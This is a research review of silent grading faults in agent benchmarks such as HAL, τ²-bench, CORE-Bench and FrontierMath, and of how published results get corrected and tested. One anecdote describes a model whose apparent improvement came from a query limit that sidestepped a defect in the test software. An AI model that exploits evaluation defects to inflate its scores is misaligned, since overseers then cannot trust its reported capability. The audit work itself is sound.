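*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) applied the method to two public leaderboards. One was the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which runs many models on many benchmarks and publishes the records. The other was the leaderboard for τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. The audit took a few days and required no calls to a language model.

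### Half the episodes never reached the grader

HAL ran the airline section of τ-bench with two scaffolds: Tool-Calling, which was written for the benchmark, and HAL's own Generalist, which is meant for any task. In each episode, the agent handles a request from a customer simulated by a language model. Liu looked at the 41 of 50 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the airline's database. Across the nine models that HAL had run with both scaffolds, the Generalist scored 13 percentage points lower than Tool-Calling, and it did worse with eight of the nine. A reader could easily conclude that general-purpose agents do much worse on specialised work.

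The real cause was how the Generalist ended its conversations. τ-bench computes a score only when an episode formally ends, which happens when the agent uses a tool that ends the conversation, such as handing the customer over to a human, or when the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist works through the task on its own, sends one closing message and exits. The simulated customer usually doesn't answer that message with the stop signal, so the grader never checks the database and HAL stores a reward of zero, as it would for a failure.

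As a result, the grader scored 98% of Tool-Calling's episodes but only 51% of the Generalist's. The Generalist's unscored episodes had a median length of nine actions, far below any step limit, so the agent had not run out of time.

Liu replayed the agent's own actions from the ungraded episodes in the version of the environment that HAL specifies, then applied the original reward function. The Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43, Tool-Calling's barely changed, and the gap closed to a tie. Six of the nine models show how much the correction varied:

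| Model | Tool-Calling | Generalist, published | Generalist, all episodes graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| o3 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| o4-mini | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

The Generalist still trails with seven of the nine models, but with four of those the gap is only one or two points. Each of its scores is based on 40 to 82 episodes, for a standard error of roughly 5 to 8 points, so the small gaps could be due to chance. Liu relies on the direction of the shift, which favours the Generalist with every model. The correction also reversed 48 of the 351 pairwise rankings among the 27 individual runs.

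Leaving out the ungraded episodes would have produced a different error, putting the Generalist far ahead of Tool-Calling. If the 51% figure also holds for these 41 tasks, the grader passed about 59% of the Generalist episodes it scored (0.30/0.51), while Liu's replay passed only about 27% of the ungraded ones (0.13/0.49).

The tie also depends on a lenient scoring rule. Zhu and colleagues had found that an agent passes every τ-bench task that requires no database change if it leaves the database alone. Most of the Generalist's gain came from these tasks. Tool-Calling gets the same credit for them, so the comparison is fair, but the passes are weak evidence of skill. On tasks that require a change, the Generalist's accuracy rose only from 0.28 to 0.33. In all 23 newly passed episodes on those tasks, the agent had made the required change itself, so HAL had recorded solved tasks as failures.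 Liu doesn't report whether the two scaffolds also tie on these tasks alone.

Tool-Calling and the Generalist also differ in ways that regrading can't remove. They have different step limits, and Tool-Calling receives the airline's policy in its instructions, while the Generalist has to open a file to read it.

### Actions the agent never took

A second fault let Liu tell which episodes the grader had scored. To determine the correct final state of the database, the grader resets it and carries out the reference solution. It does this with the same function the agent uses, which adds every action to a list. HAL then stores the whole list, including the grader's actions, as the agent's.

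Liu compared the lists with the models' raw output and found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. Fifty-eight records contain the complete reference solution even though the agent made no tool calls.

The grader's extra actions usually come at the end of a record. But when the Generalist hands a customer over to a human, the grader runs before the scaffold sends its closing message, so the grader's actions end up in the middle. Liu missed this at first too. The first version of the audit, in September 2026, checked for the grader's actions only at the end of each record and so misclassified 73 graded episodes as ungraded. Liu posted a correction in November. With the revised method, rerunning the grader at each recorded ending reproduced the stored reward in all 1,951 graded records.

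The fault does not appear to have changed any scores, but it makes the records misleading for anyone who uses them to count an agent's actions, train a model or search for cheating. Among records whose reference solution has at least two steps, replaying the stored actions reproduced the recorded reward only 70% of the time. Removing the grader's actions first raised this to 92%.

### A cost column that was sometimes double

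HAL also publishes what each run cost, so that readers can weigh accuracy against cost. Its logging software can record one model call twice, once for the wrapper code that makes the call and once for the provider's code underneath. Both entries contain the same response and token count, and HAL added the two counts together.

Whether a call appeared twice depended on the scaffold and the model's provider, so the double counting distorted cost comparisons between agents. The reported usage was exactly twice the true figure in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. Across the runs with usage data, the total reported cost was 36.5% too high. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, all ten runs with the simplest scaffold had correct costs, while most runs with the other two were listed at about double. An agent that cost $60 could therefore appear more expensive than one that cost $100.

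For example, HAL lists a cost of $149.98 for Claude Opus 4.1 on the fifty airline tasks, twice the true figure of $74.99, because duplicate log entries were counted. Readers can't detect the error from the cost column alone. HAL's team had removed the duplicates when it prepared the same logs for a different analysis, but separate code computed the costs.

### When regrading goes wrong

τ²-bench has a command for regrading old records with new grading code, which is supposed to keep old and new scores comparable. Liu ran it on public records under four versions of the software and found three different outcomes.

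The developers had announced that their grading fixes for the banking tasks would raise scores and that old and new results were not comparable. Liu confirmed that no pass became a failure. The regrade still reversed 4 of the 136 pairwise rankings among 17 submissions and moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

The developers had changed the success criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. They listed the changes but didn't warn that scores were no longer comparable. Regrading four older files changed the result of 77 out of 800 episodes, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. Scores changed by −7 to +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places.

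The telecom result was wrong. Some of the records came from solo mode, in which the agent also uses the tools that normally belong to the customer. The command recognised solo mode by one particular agent name, but four files came from a closely related agent with a different name. For those files, it rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools, and every attempt to use one returned a "not found" message. The command printed a warning for each call but still produced a score, because an earlier release had made replays more tolerant to keep old files usable. The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, one of them from 0.99 to 0.17. A companion file with the recognised name kept its original score, which isolates the name check as the cause.

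These cases are weaker evidence of spurious published claims than the HAL findings are. The banking change was a proper correction, and Liu doesn't identify a published score that the telecom fault had corrupted. The cases do show that a recomputed number can be less reliable than the original.

### Warnings beside unchanged numbers

Liu reported the HAL faults on 3 September 2026. HAL's maintainers reproduced all three and added notices to the leaderboard. On the airline page, they now call the Generalist's scores a lower bound that readers can't compare directly with Tool-Calling's. In other notices, they explain that some costs are too high by varying amounts and advise users to remove the grader's actions from the records before studying them.

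The numbers had not changed by 3 November. The maintainers had not recalculated the costs, and the downloadable records still contained the grader's actions. A notice on a web page doesn't reach people who have already downloaded the data or copied a score. The developers of τ-bench and τ²-bench had not replied to Liu's reports by then. An outside contributor had written a fix for the solo-mode check, but nobody had merged it into the software.

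HAL and τ²-bench are not a random sample of leaderboards, so the audit can't show how common such faults are. Liu has not measured how many more exist but reasonably expects many, because other benchmarks also wait for an episode to end before grading it, and every new scaffold may end episodes in its own way.

### CORE-Bench and the capable agent

Like the bug that left the Generalist's episodes ungraded, grading faults in CORE-Bench hid capability. They explain part of Claude Opus 4.5's rise from 42% to 95%, mentioned earlier. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 announcement from the team behind both HAL and CORE-Bench, reports that replacing the team's own scaffold with Anthropic's Claude Code raised the score from 42% to 78% with the grading unchanged. Correcting the grading then raised it to 95%, so about two-thirds of the gain came from the scaffold.

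The scaffold's effect depended on the model. Claude Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points lower with Claude Code than with the original scaffold, while Sonnet 4.5 scored 18 points higher.

One of the grading faults came from a sensible-looking use of statistics. The developers had run each task three times by hand and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a fourth result should fall. By the usual formula for three runs, the interval is

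mean ± 4.97 × s

where s is the standard deviation of the three results. This works if the results vary a little. If the code always gives the same result, s is zero, and the interval shrinks to a single point. Any rounding then counts as an error, which would explain why the grader rejected the rounded answer "96.12".

Other tasks had ambiguous instructions, and the grader rejected valid interpretations. After checking Opus 4.5's answers by hand, the developers judged them correct on eight tasks in total. They removed a ninth task because the paper's dataset was no longer online.

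The developers hadn't noticed these faults when they built the benchmark, because the best agents then solved only about 20% of the tasks. If 18% of tasks reject correct answers, and those tasks are of average difficulty, an agent that can solve 20% of the benchmark loses about 4 points, while one that can solve 95% loses about 17. Better agents also find correct methods that the developers never considered. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in τ²-bench that Opus 4.5 failed because it found a loophole in the airline's policy, even though its solution was better for the customer.

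Regrading only one agent can exaggerate its lead. The leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists Opus 4.5 with Claude Code at 77.78% and adds "95.5% w/ manual validation". No other agent has a manually validated score. Sonnet 4.5, in second place with 62.22%, may also have given good answers that the grader rejected. Comparing 95.5% with 62.22% suggests a lead of 33 points, but the lead is 16 points when both agents are graded automatically.

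### Errors in 42% of FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, most of them unpublished. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research level. A model can run Python code as it works, and it submits its answer as a short program whose output the grader checks. Epoch AI developed the benchmark with funding from OpenAI and maintains it.

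Two corrections from January 2026 show when stored answers are enough to correct a score. According to the changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, one problem had a faulty grader, so Epoch regraded the stored answers and found that five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had been right. Another problem was misstated, so the stored answers were to the wrong question and Epoch had to run models again. It reran only those that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, and GPT-5.2 Pro and one setting of GPT-5.2 solved the corrected problem. A public example problem also contained a mistake, and several models had correctly solved it as written.

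The scale of the problem emerged later that year. In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch released a second version on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists the changes:

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
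| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that scores rose across the board while the rankings stayed similar. This suggests that the errors mostly caused correct answers to be marked wrong, and that they lowered most models' scores by similar amounts. They therefore undermined claims about how much mathematics AI could do more than claims about which model was best.

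The size of the rise is harder to establish. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consulting firm's article that takes its figures from several sources, reports that GPT-5.5 at a high effort setting went from about 35.4% to 72.5% on Tier 4. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* puts the later score at about 75%.

The corrections alone can't quite explain this. Two problems in Tier 4 are public and don't count towards the score, which leaves 48 in the old version and 41 in the new one. The number of solved problems therefore rose from 17 to about 30, a gain of 13, but Epoch corrected only 12. Even if GPT-5.5 solved all 12, the two runs must also have differed in luck or settings.

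The errors also affected a forecast. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (October 2025) pooled more than 100 runs of various models and found that 57% of the private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 had been solved at least once. Extrapolating from the shrinking gains of additional runs, it estimated that these models would not pass 70% even with unlimited runs. It allowed for errors in 10% of problems, well above the 2% that Epoch knew of, and concluded that about 20% of the benchmark was probably beyond the models' ability.

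The true error rate in these tiers was about 43%, so roughly 57% of the problems had no known error, the same share that models had solved. The match may be partly a coincidence, since some flawed problems were probably still solvable and some sound ones too hard, but it makes the original interpretation doubtful. As a check, the researcher had picked ten unsolved problems and run GPT-5 another 100 times on each, without success. But any model, however good, would also fail a problem whose stored answer was wrong.

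Epoch has recalculated only some of its past scores. It started with a selection of notable models, according to posts collected in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. A chart that combined old scores for early models with new scores for later ones would exaggerate progress.

### Who looks for which bugs

The CORE-Bench case fits the earlier argument that developers have more reason to look for bugs when their own scores are low. Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher, reported the grading errors, and fixing them helped Anthropic's Opus 4.5. Carlini was right, and the benchmark's developers checked the results themselves. But Anthropic would not have benefited from an equally careful search for tasks that Opus 4.5 had passed undeservedly.

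Suppose bugs raise 10% of published scores and lower another 10%, and developers find 80% of the bugs that lower scores but only 20% of those that raise them. Of every 100 scores, eight would then remain too high and two too low. Four out of five remaining errors would favour the developer, even though bugs were equally common in both directions.

The percentages in that example are invented, and the asymmetry is supported only by argument, because none of these audits measured how often developers find each kind of bug. To measure this, a study would have to audit a random sample of published scores, count the errors that raised scores and those that lowered them, and record which ones the developers already knew about.

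Some cases don't fit this pattern. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes how Buleandra, of Anthropic's Applied AI team, found a large improvement in a newer model and was about to report it to Anthropic's researchers. Buleandra first read the transcripts and saw that the model had started adding a limit to its database queries, which happened to avoid a defect in the test software. After Buleandra repaired the defect, much of the improvement disappeared. Arize sells evaluation software and the result was internal, so the story shows only that some developers check favorable results.

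The HAL audit is an exception in the other direction. The fault made HAL's own agent, the Generalist, look worse, but an outsider found it. HAL's team may have had little stake in whether its agent won. People also look for a fault behind a low score only if the score surprises them, and most people would expect a general-purpose agent to lose to a specialised one.

Unlike a developer, its competitors gain from finding bugs that inflate its score. They can recompute that score only if the developer publishes the records. Even then, it may take some work. For example, HAL encrypts its records, so Liu had to decrypt them with a script from HAL's website.

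## How often published results are corrected

Epoch AI recalculated some of its old scores after correcting FrontierMath, while HAL's maintainers left their faulty numbers in place and put warnings beside them. It is unclear which response is more typical, because there appears to be no census of corrections in reinforcement learning or agent research, only individual cases and surveys of related problems.

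### What a census would have to count

A census would need three rates, each with a different denominator:

- the share of environments and graders that contain a bug that can affect scores
- the share of these bugs that change a published conclusion, such as which method is best
- the share of the resulting false conclusions that someone later corrects

Readers can learn little from the number of corrections alone about how often bugs falsify conclusions or how often researchers correct the false ones. Suppose 60 faulty environments are each used in 20 papers, giving 1,200 published conclusions. If the bugs falsify 5% of the conclusions and researchers correct one in ten of those, there are six corrections and 54 false conclusions remain. If the bugs falsify only 1% and researchers correct half, there are also six corrections, but only six false conclusions remain.

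A large share of agent benchmarks probably have a faulty grader, since BenchJack and Zhu et al. both found faults in most of the benchmarks they examined. But they examined well-known benchmarks rather than a random sample.

Evidence on how often a bug changes a conclusion is mixed. Correcting FrontierMath left the rankings similar, but using the same reward function throughout a Meta-World comparison reversed a published ranking. Moumni and colleagues found no detectable change after fixing their random number generator, and they write that an audit of one project can't show how common such defects are elsewhere. The evidence on what share of false conclusions researchers correct consists only of individual cases.

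### Why counting errata doesn't work

A journal can correct a specific error by publishing an erratum, or it can retract the whole paper, but machine-learning researchers publish mostly at conferences. According to Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, the largest conferences have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper after acceptance and no way for authors to attach an erratum. Nobody can force authors to withdraw a paper, and they rarely do so voluntarily, even after admitting a mistake. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they rely partly on anecdotes and personal experience, because peer-reviewed evidence is scarce.

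In a reply reproduced in the blog post *IEEE's refusal to issue corrections* (2020), the engineering society IEEE said it treats conference proceedings as a snapshot of what participants received. It will correct a misspelled name in its database but won't edit a published paper unless the file is unreadable.

PMLR, which publishes the proceedings of many machine-learning conferences, allows changes to a published PDF with permission from the volume's editor, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The change history is on GitHub, so someone could search it for corrections, but they would have to separate changes to results from spelling fixes.

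Policy is unsettled even for errors that anyone can check. The blogger Jessica reports in *Machine learning research is not serious research* that at least 53 papers accepted at the NeurIPS 2025 conference cited a source that doesn't exist. Computer scientists were debating whether conferences should retract such papers or let the authors correct them.

Retraction statistics don't show how often machine-learning results are corrected. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) analyses 46,087 retractions, including those by IEEE and the computing society ACM, but does not cover NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, the main machine-learning conferences. Most retractions also have causes other than error. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) matched about 12,650 retracted papers from all sciences to a large collection of scientific texts. Only 27% of the retraction notices cited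 errors or unreliable results. Others cited manipulated peer review, duplicated images or plagiarism.

Many researchers also post their papers on the preprint server arXiv, where they can withdraw or replace them. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) starts from 6,018 withdrawals up to September 2024 that appear to result from critical errors. These cover all subjects on arXiv, and some authors gave no more detail than "some mistakes". The paper uses the withdrawals to build a test for AI reviewers, so it excludes errors that a reader was unlikely to detect from the manuscript, including bugs in code.

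A replacement preprint can work as a proper erratum. The second version of *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a simulation study, includes a correction note. Generation had stopped early for two sets of strategies written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, leaving 21 and 7 strategies instead of 75. The author updated the affected tables, and the verdicts on the paper's four hypotheses did not change. The note reports the cause, size and effect of a silent fault, which a census would need.

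Most fixes to environments and graders leave no such note in a paper. SWE-bench's maintainers released new copies of the tasks, Gymnasium's developers gave the game Taxi a new version number, and HAL's maintainers posted notices, all of which a search for errata would miss.

Informal records can also disappear. From 2018 until it closed in mid-2025, the website Papers with Code linked papers to their code and to leaderboards. López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca (2026), in *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible*, write that some of its information can't be recovered, including old leaderboards and links to independent versions of the code.

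*Every Eval Ever* (2026) introduces a shared repository of evaluation results and proposes a format that would make corrections easy to count. A corrected result gets a new record, and the old record stays with a link to its replacement. A retracted result also stays, with a flag and a brief reason. Nobody had yet disputed a record when the proposal appeared.

### How long corrections took

The table lists cases described earlier for which dates are available. "None reported" means that the account of the fault mentions no change to the original paper or score.

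| Case | Claim or release | Fault reported or fixed | Form of correction | Original amended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO's *Atlantis* score | 2017 | 2019 | Criticism in a later paper | None reported |
| Sliding in the Habitat Challenge | 2019 | 2020 | New setting in the next challenge | None reported |
| CAGE 2 competition | July 2022 | August 2022 | Software patch | None reported |
| MOORE's lead on Meta-World | 2024 | 2025 | Later paper and named versions | None reported |
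| Sakana AI's kernels | February 2025 | February 2025 | Post on X, then a revised paper | Web page replaced |
| Rainy weather in Taxi | June 2025 | April 2026 | New version number | None reported |
| Epoch AI's FrontierMath forecast | October 2025 | May 2026 | New version of the benchmark | Some scores recalculated |
| METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | March 2026 | New figure and a dated note | Yes |
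| HAL's airline scores | Not dated | September 2026 | Notices on the leaderboard | Not by November 2026 |

None of these corrections was an erratum. The only erratum among the cases in the earlier sections concerned C51's score on *Atlantis*.

The delays range from two days, for Sakana AI, to about two years, but they understate how long faults last because the table can only include faults that someone has found. A bug in a 2025 benchmark that takes five years to find will not appear in such a table until 2030. Access also affects the delay. An outsider could expose Sakana AI's error quickly because the company had published its kernels.

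Delays were similar for some disputed papers outside agent research. Schaeffer and colleagues describe two prize-winning conference papers, from 2022 and 2023, that critics answered within the same year. A 2018 paper in *Nature* described brain-like patterns in neural networks, and critics argued in 2022 that the researchers' own design choices had put the patterns there.

### A formal place for refutations

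Schaeffer and colleagues propose that the main conferences create a "Refutations and Critiques" track. Researchers could submit criticism of earlier papers, including their own, and researchers whose work is criticised could take part in the review. The aim is to give criticism the same standing as the original claim, because it often gets much less attention now. One published critique of a well-known paper on image recognition has 2% as many citations as the paper. In another case, a researcher found that a new training method had beaten only a badly tuned competitor, but described this only on Twitter because they believed the field would not value a paper about it.

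NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* has since announced that a long-running reproducibility challenge will be an official track at the NeurIPS conference that opens in Sydney on 6 December 2026. Papers must first pass review at the journal TMLR, and failed reproductions are as welcome as successful ones. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes the track as an experiment. The announcement doesn't mention adding notices to the original papers, so someone who reads only the original may never learn that a reproduction failed.

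López-Moreno and colleagues propose that journals and proceedings accept verification reports from outsiders and award each article up to two badges, displayed on the article itself. Of the journals they reviewed, only *IEEE Access* had any procedure for verification after publication. The badges would mark successes, so a missing badge could mean that a reproduction had failed or that nobody had tried. An outsider could earn an article a badge by rerunning the original code and confirming the results, but this would not reveal a bug in that code.

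### Surveys of reproducibility

This limitation applies to much of the research on reproducibility. Gundersen and Kjensmo (2018), in *State of the Art*, define three degrees:

| Degree | Code for the AI method | Data |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Same | Same |
| R2 | New | Same |
| R3 | New | Different |

In agent research, the environment takes the place of the data, so a bug like the forgotten flag in the corridor example would inflate the score under both R1 and R2. Only an R3 test, which uses a different environment, has a good chance of exposing it. Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* argues for a stricter standard, under which a bug that changes a paper's findings makes the paper irreproducible even if the code gives the same numbers every time.

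Gundersen and Kjensmo took 100 papers from each of four conferences held between 2013 and 2016 and checked whether the 325 empirical ones documented 16 items, such as the test data, source code and hardware. They did not rerun any experiments. No paper documented all 16 items. On average, papers documented 24% of the items needed for R1, 25% for R2 and 26% for R3. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) later cited this survey as an indirect estimate that 26% of such research is reproducible, but 26% is the average share of R3 items documented, not the share of papers that someone could reproduce.

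Documentation has improved since then. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to check 56,800 papers from five conferences. The share of empirical papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. They estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64%, using success rates from an earlier replication study. For 2024, 64% of papers had open code and data, and another 27% had only open data:

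0.86 × 64% + 0.33 × 27% ≈ 64%

The rate of 0.86 comes from only seven papers, six of which the earlier study reproduced. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 97%, and using 49% would lower the 2024 estimate to about 40%. These figures don't measure how many environments have bugs. Open code makes bugs easier to find, as when Monaci and colleagues discovered that sliding had been left on in FGPrompt.

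A failed reproduction is weak evidence of an environment bug, because the cause may instead be the agent's code or chance. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson, Islam and colleagues tested three implementations of a learning method called TRPO on the simulated runner HalfCheetah. With the same network size, the average scores were 1,939, 834 and 205. They also trained ten agents that differed only in their random seeds, then split them into two groups of five. The learning curves of the two groups differed significantly.

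### Counts of errors in published papers

The closest large count is of papers with data leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the model during training. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collected reviews that had found leakage in 294 papers from 17 fields. By May 2024, the running list on the Princeton website had grown to 648 papers from 30 fields.

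Twenty of the 41 reviews on that list give both the number of papers examined and the number affected. Together they found leakage in 560 of 1,014 papers, or 55%. The rate ranged from 15% in a review of brain imaging to 100% in two others. The 55% figure is not an estimate of the rate in science generally, because the list includes only reviews that found a problem.

Kapoor and Narayanan also tested whether leakage changed conclusions. They examined 12 papers on predicting civil war and found leakage in four, which nobody could have detected by reading the papers alone. All four had claimed that complex models beat logistic regression, a much older statistical method, but the advantage disappeared after correction.

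Seed leakage in an environment works similarly, so these figures make it plausible that such errors can be common and serious. They don't give an error rate for agent research, because Kapoor and Narayanan studied scientists who use machine learning to answer questions in their own fields and excluded research on machine-learning methods.

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built an error checker from the language model GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 randomly chosen machine-learning papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and TMLR. It flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, mostly in mathematics. About 27% of the papers had at least one that might affect the results or how readers interpret them. The average for NeurIPS papers rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025.

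The researchers checked 316 flags by hand and confirmed 83.2% of them. When they inserted 90 errors into copies of five of their own papers, the checker found 60%. If both rates held for the whole sample, the average paper would contain about 6.5 mistakes (4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60). This estimate is rough because inserted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, and all 316 flags came from papers with at least one potentially serious mistake.

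The checker reads only the paper, so it can catch a wrong formula or a table that contradicts the text, but not a number copied correctly from a faulty simulator. *Position* (2026), a paper on making research easier to verify, warns that mistakes in code can invalidate an experiment without being visible in the paper.

*ReproBridge* (2026) comes closer to implementation bugs by comparing papers with their code. An AI-assisted analysis found 238 cases in which the code contradicted an explicit statement in the paper. In a separate example, a paper gave a learning rate of 0.0001 and its code used 0.001. Nobody validated the 238 findings by hand or measured their effect on scores. A mismatch may also be an error in the paper, with the code working as its developers intended. The same kind of comparison could be a practical way to look for bugs in an environment if its documentation states how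 it should behave.

### What later papers do with a wrong number

Even a formal retraction doesn't stop later citations. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* drew a random sample of papers from all sciences that had been retracted for at least two years. Of the 397 in the OpenAlex database, 212 (53%) were cited a year or more after retraction. There were 2,210 such citations, 637 of them to a single paper, and the median paper had one. Some of these citations may criticize the retracted work. OpenAlex marked 392 of the 397 papers as retracted, so anyone who looked them up there could see this.

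Schaeffer and colleagues trace an error that spread through later research without a retraction. It concerns best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and a second model picks the best. A 2020 OpenAI paper gave a formula for how far this moves the model from its original behaviour:

log n − (n − 1)/n

Other researchers used the formula to study what happens when a model optimises too strongly for a reward. By 2024, further work had shown that the formula gives only an upper bound on the true distance. For example, if a model always writes the same answer, picking the best of ten changes nothing, so the true distance is zero, but the formula gives about 1.4. Schaeffer and colleagues know of no one who has checked whether the correct value changes the earlier results.

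This was a mathematical error, not a bug in an environment. The Meta-World comparison that McLean and colleagues overturned did involve an environment. The paper on MOORE compared its own score with one from an older method. An erratum to the older paper could not have prevented the mistake, because the older score was correct for the reward function used to obtain it.

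## Regression tests for environments and graders

A regression test could have caught the change to Meta-World's reward function. Such a test runs automatically after every change and compares the software's behaviour with its earlier behaviour or with a specification. If the developers had stored the rewards for a few fixed sequences of arm movements, the test would have failed because the new function produced different rewards. Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018) wrote in *TOYBOX* that reinforcement learning had no common practice equivalent to regression testing. Several libraries now supply tests, though the ones that take the least effort to use cover very little.

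### Interface checks and seed tests

An interface check tests whether an environment follows the conventions that training code relies on. Gymnasium's version (Farama Foundation, *Source code for gymnasium.utils.env_checker*) resets the environment, takes a few steps and checks that the observations have the declared format and range. It also checks that every call returns new data, because an environment that reuses one array would overwrite observations the trainer had kept.

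The same program also tests seeding. It resets the environment twice with seed 123, takes the same action after each reset, and requires the observation, reward and ending to match. It takes only one step, which is enough for most environments according to a comment in the code. When it tries a different seed, it checks only that the random number generator is in a different state, not that the observations differ. A maze that ignores the generator and always has the same layout would pass.

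PettingZoo's seed test compares two copies of an environment with the same seed, then compares one copy with itself after a reset. The test can run for longer, and Farama Foundation's *Testing Environments* warns that some environments fail only long after the start. Another test checks that episodes have the right length, because off-by-one mistakes are easy to make. A third saves the observations as pictures for a person to inspect.

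A seed test is stronger if the environment has already run some episodes. In the bug report *check_step_determinism obscur working*, qgallouedec (2024) described a simulated robot arm that failed Gymnasium's checker but passed when the same comparison was run manually. A Gymnasium developer could reproduce the failure only by running two short episodes before resetting to the original seed. Readings for the object the arm handles then differed by up to 0.0017. Some hidden state had probably survived the reset, but nobody in the discussion identified it.

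None of these checks can verify that a reward is correct. Gou and Lu add that checks for impossible values would also miss an observation that is one step old.

### Properties that must always hold

A tester who doesn't know an environment's exact output may still know some properties it must have. For example, a queue should be empty after a reset, the number of rejected vehicles can't exceed the total, and rewards should stay within their stated limits. Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* for MO-Gymnasium, a collection of tasks with several rewards each, report that one release corrected some of the reward limits and added tests for them.

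Physics supplies more precise properties. Acrobot is a simulated pendulum with two links, and its observation gives each angle as a cosine and a sine. For any angle θ,

cos²θ + sin²θ = 1

Suppose a programmer swaps the sine of the first angle with the cosine of the second. Every number is still between −1 and 1, so a range check passes, but the squares in each sine-cosine pair no longer add up to 1.

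Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael tested this approach with 15 faults in their own versions of Acrobot and Reacher, including swapped observations and a mass of 1.3 instead of 1.0. Their method detected all 15, identified the broken relation each time and raised no false alarm on two correct versions. In all seven cases where a constant was wrong, it also identified which one. When they added a little noise to the observations, it detected 12 of the 15 faults.

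General statistical tests, which compare the overall distribution of states, caught 10 to 12 of the 15 faults. They also raised a false alarm on a correct version that differed only in its seed. Starting both versions from identical states and comparing them directly caught all 15 faults, even with noise. Checking known properties is therefore not essential for detecting a fault if a correct version is available for a matched run. It mainly helps identify what has gone wrong.

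A test that checks whether energy is conserved can miss large simulator errors if the time step is too long. Acrobot, a frictionless pendulum, should keep the same energy when its motor is off, but with its time step of 0.2 seconds, its energy drifts by about 0.36% over a run, enough to hide a 30% error in the mass or length of a link. With steps of 0.05 seconds, the drift falls to about 0.0004%, and the test can detect errors of 0.1%.

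### Scripted policies

A scripted policy chooses actions by a fixed rule, so a tester can predict roughly what it should score. A policy that acts randomly or does nothing should usually score badly. A known-good policy confirms that an agent can complete the task, and a known-bad one, such as one that steers into every wall, confirms that the penalties work. Gymnasium's Lunar Lander, in which the agent lands a spacecraft, comes with a hand-written landing program that could serve as the known-good policy. According to Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander*, a score of at least 200 counts as a solution.

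The expected range has to allow for luck. If a policy should succeed 10% of the time, its score over 100 episodes has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so about 95% of test runs will give a score between 4% and 16%. A test with this range would catch a bug that adds 20 points but would usually miss one that adds 2. Halving the width of the range takes four times as many episodes.

Scripted policies also test only the situations they reach. A random player would be very unlikely to complete the first level of *Q\*bert* and then find the blinking platforms.

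### ToyBox

Testing a rare situation is easier if the tester can create it directly. The Arcade Learning Environment provides the screen and the console's memory but doesn't label what the memory contains. To test an agent on a *Breakout* board with one brick left, a researcher has to play until that happens or work out which parts of the memory represent the bricks. Foley and colleagues therefore built ToyBox, a collection of rebuilt Atari games in which a program can save the state at any moment, edit it and continue from there.

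Foley and colleagues used it to test a popular claim about agents that play *Breakout*, a game in which players bounce a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. The claim was that agents learn to dig a tunnel through the wall and trap the ball behind it, where it scores quickly. They trained two agents, for 10 million and 50 million steps, and gave them boards on which a tunnel needed only one more brick removed. They tried every brick position 30 times. Each agent tended to hit the ball to the same places wherever the tunnel was, so they rejected the claim for these agents.

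The agents did better when the ball started at unusual angles. The agent with more training cleared the whole board at least once from every angle except horizontal. A ball that starts horizontally bounces between the side walls forever because the game has no gravity. Ordinary play may never produce such a start, but editing the state can expose situations like this one, in which an episode can't end.

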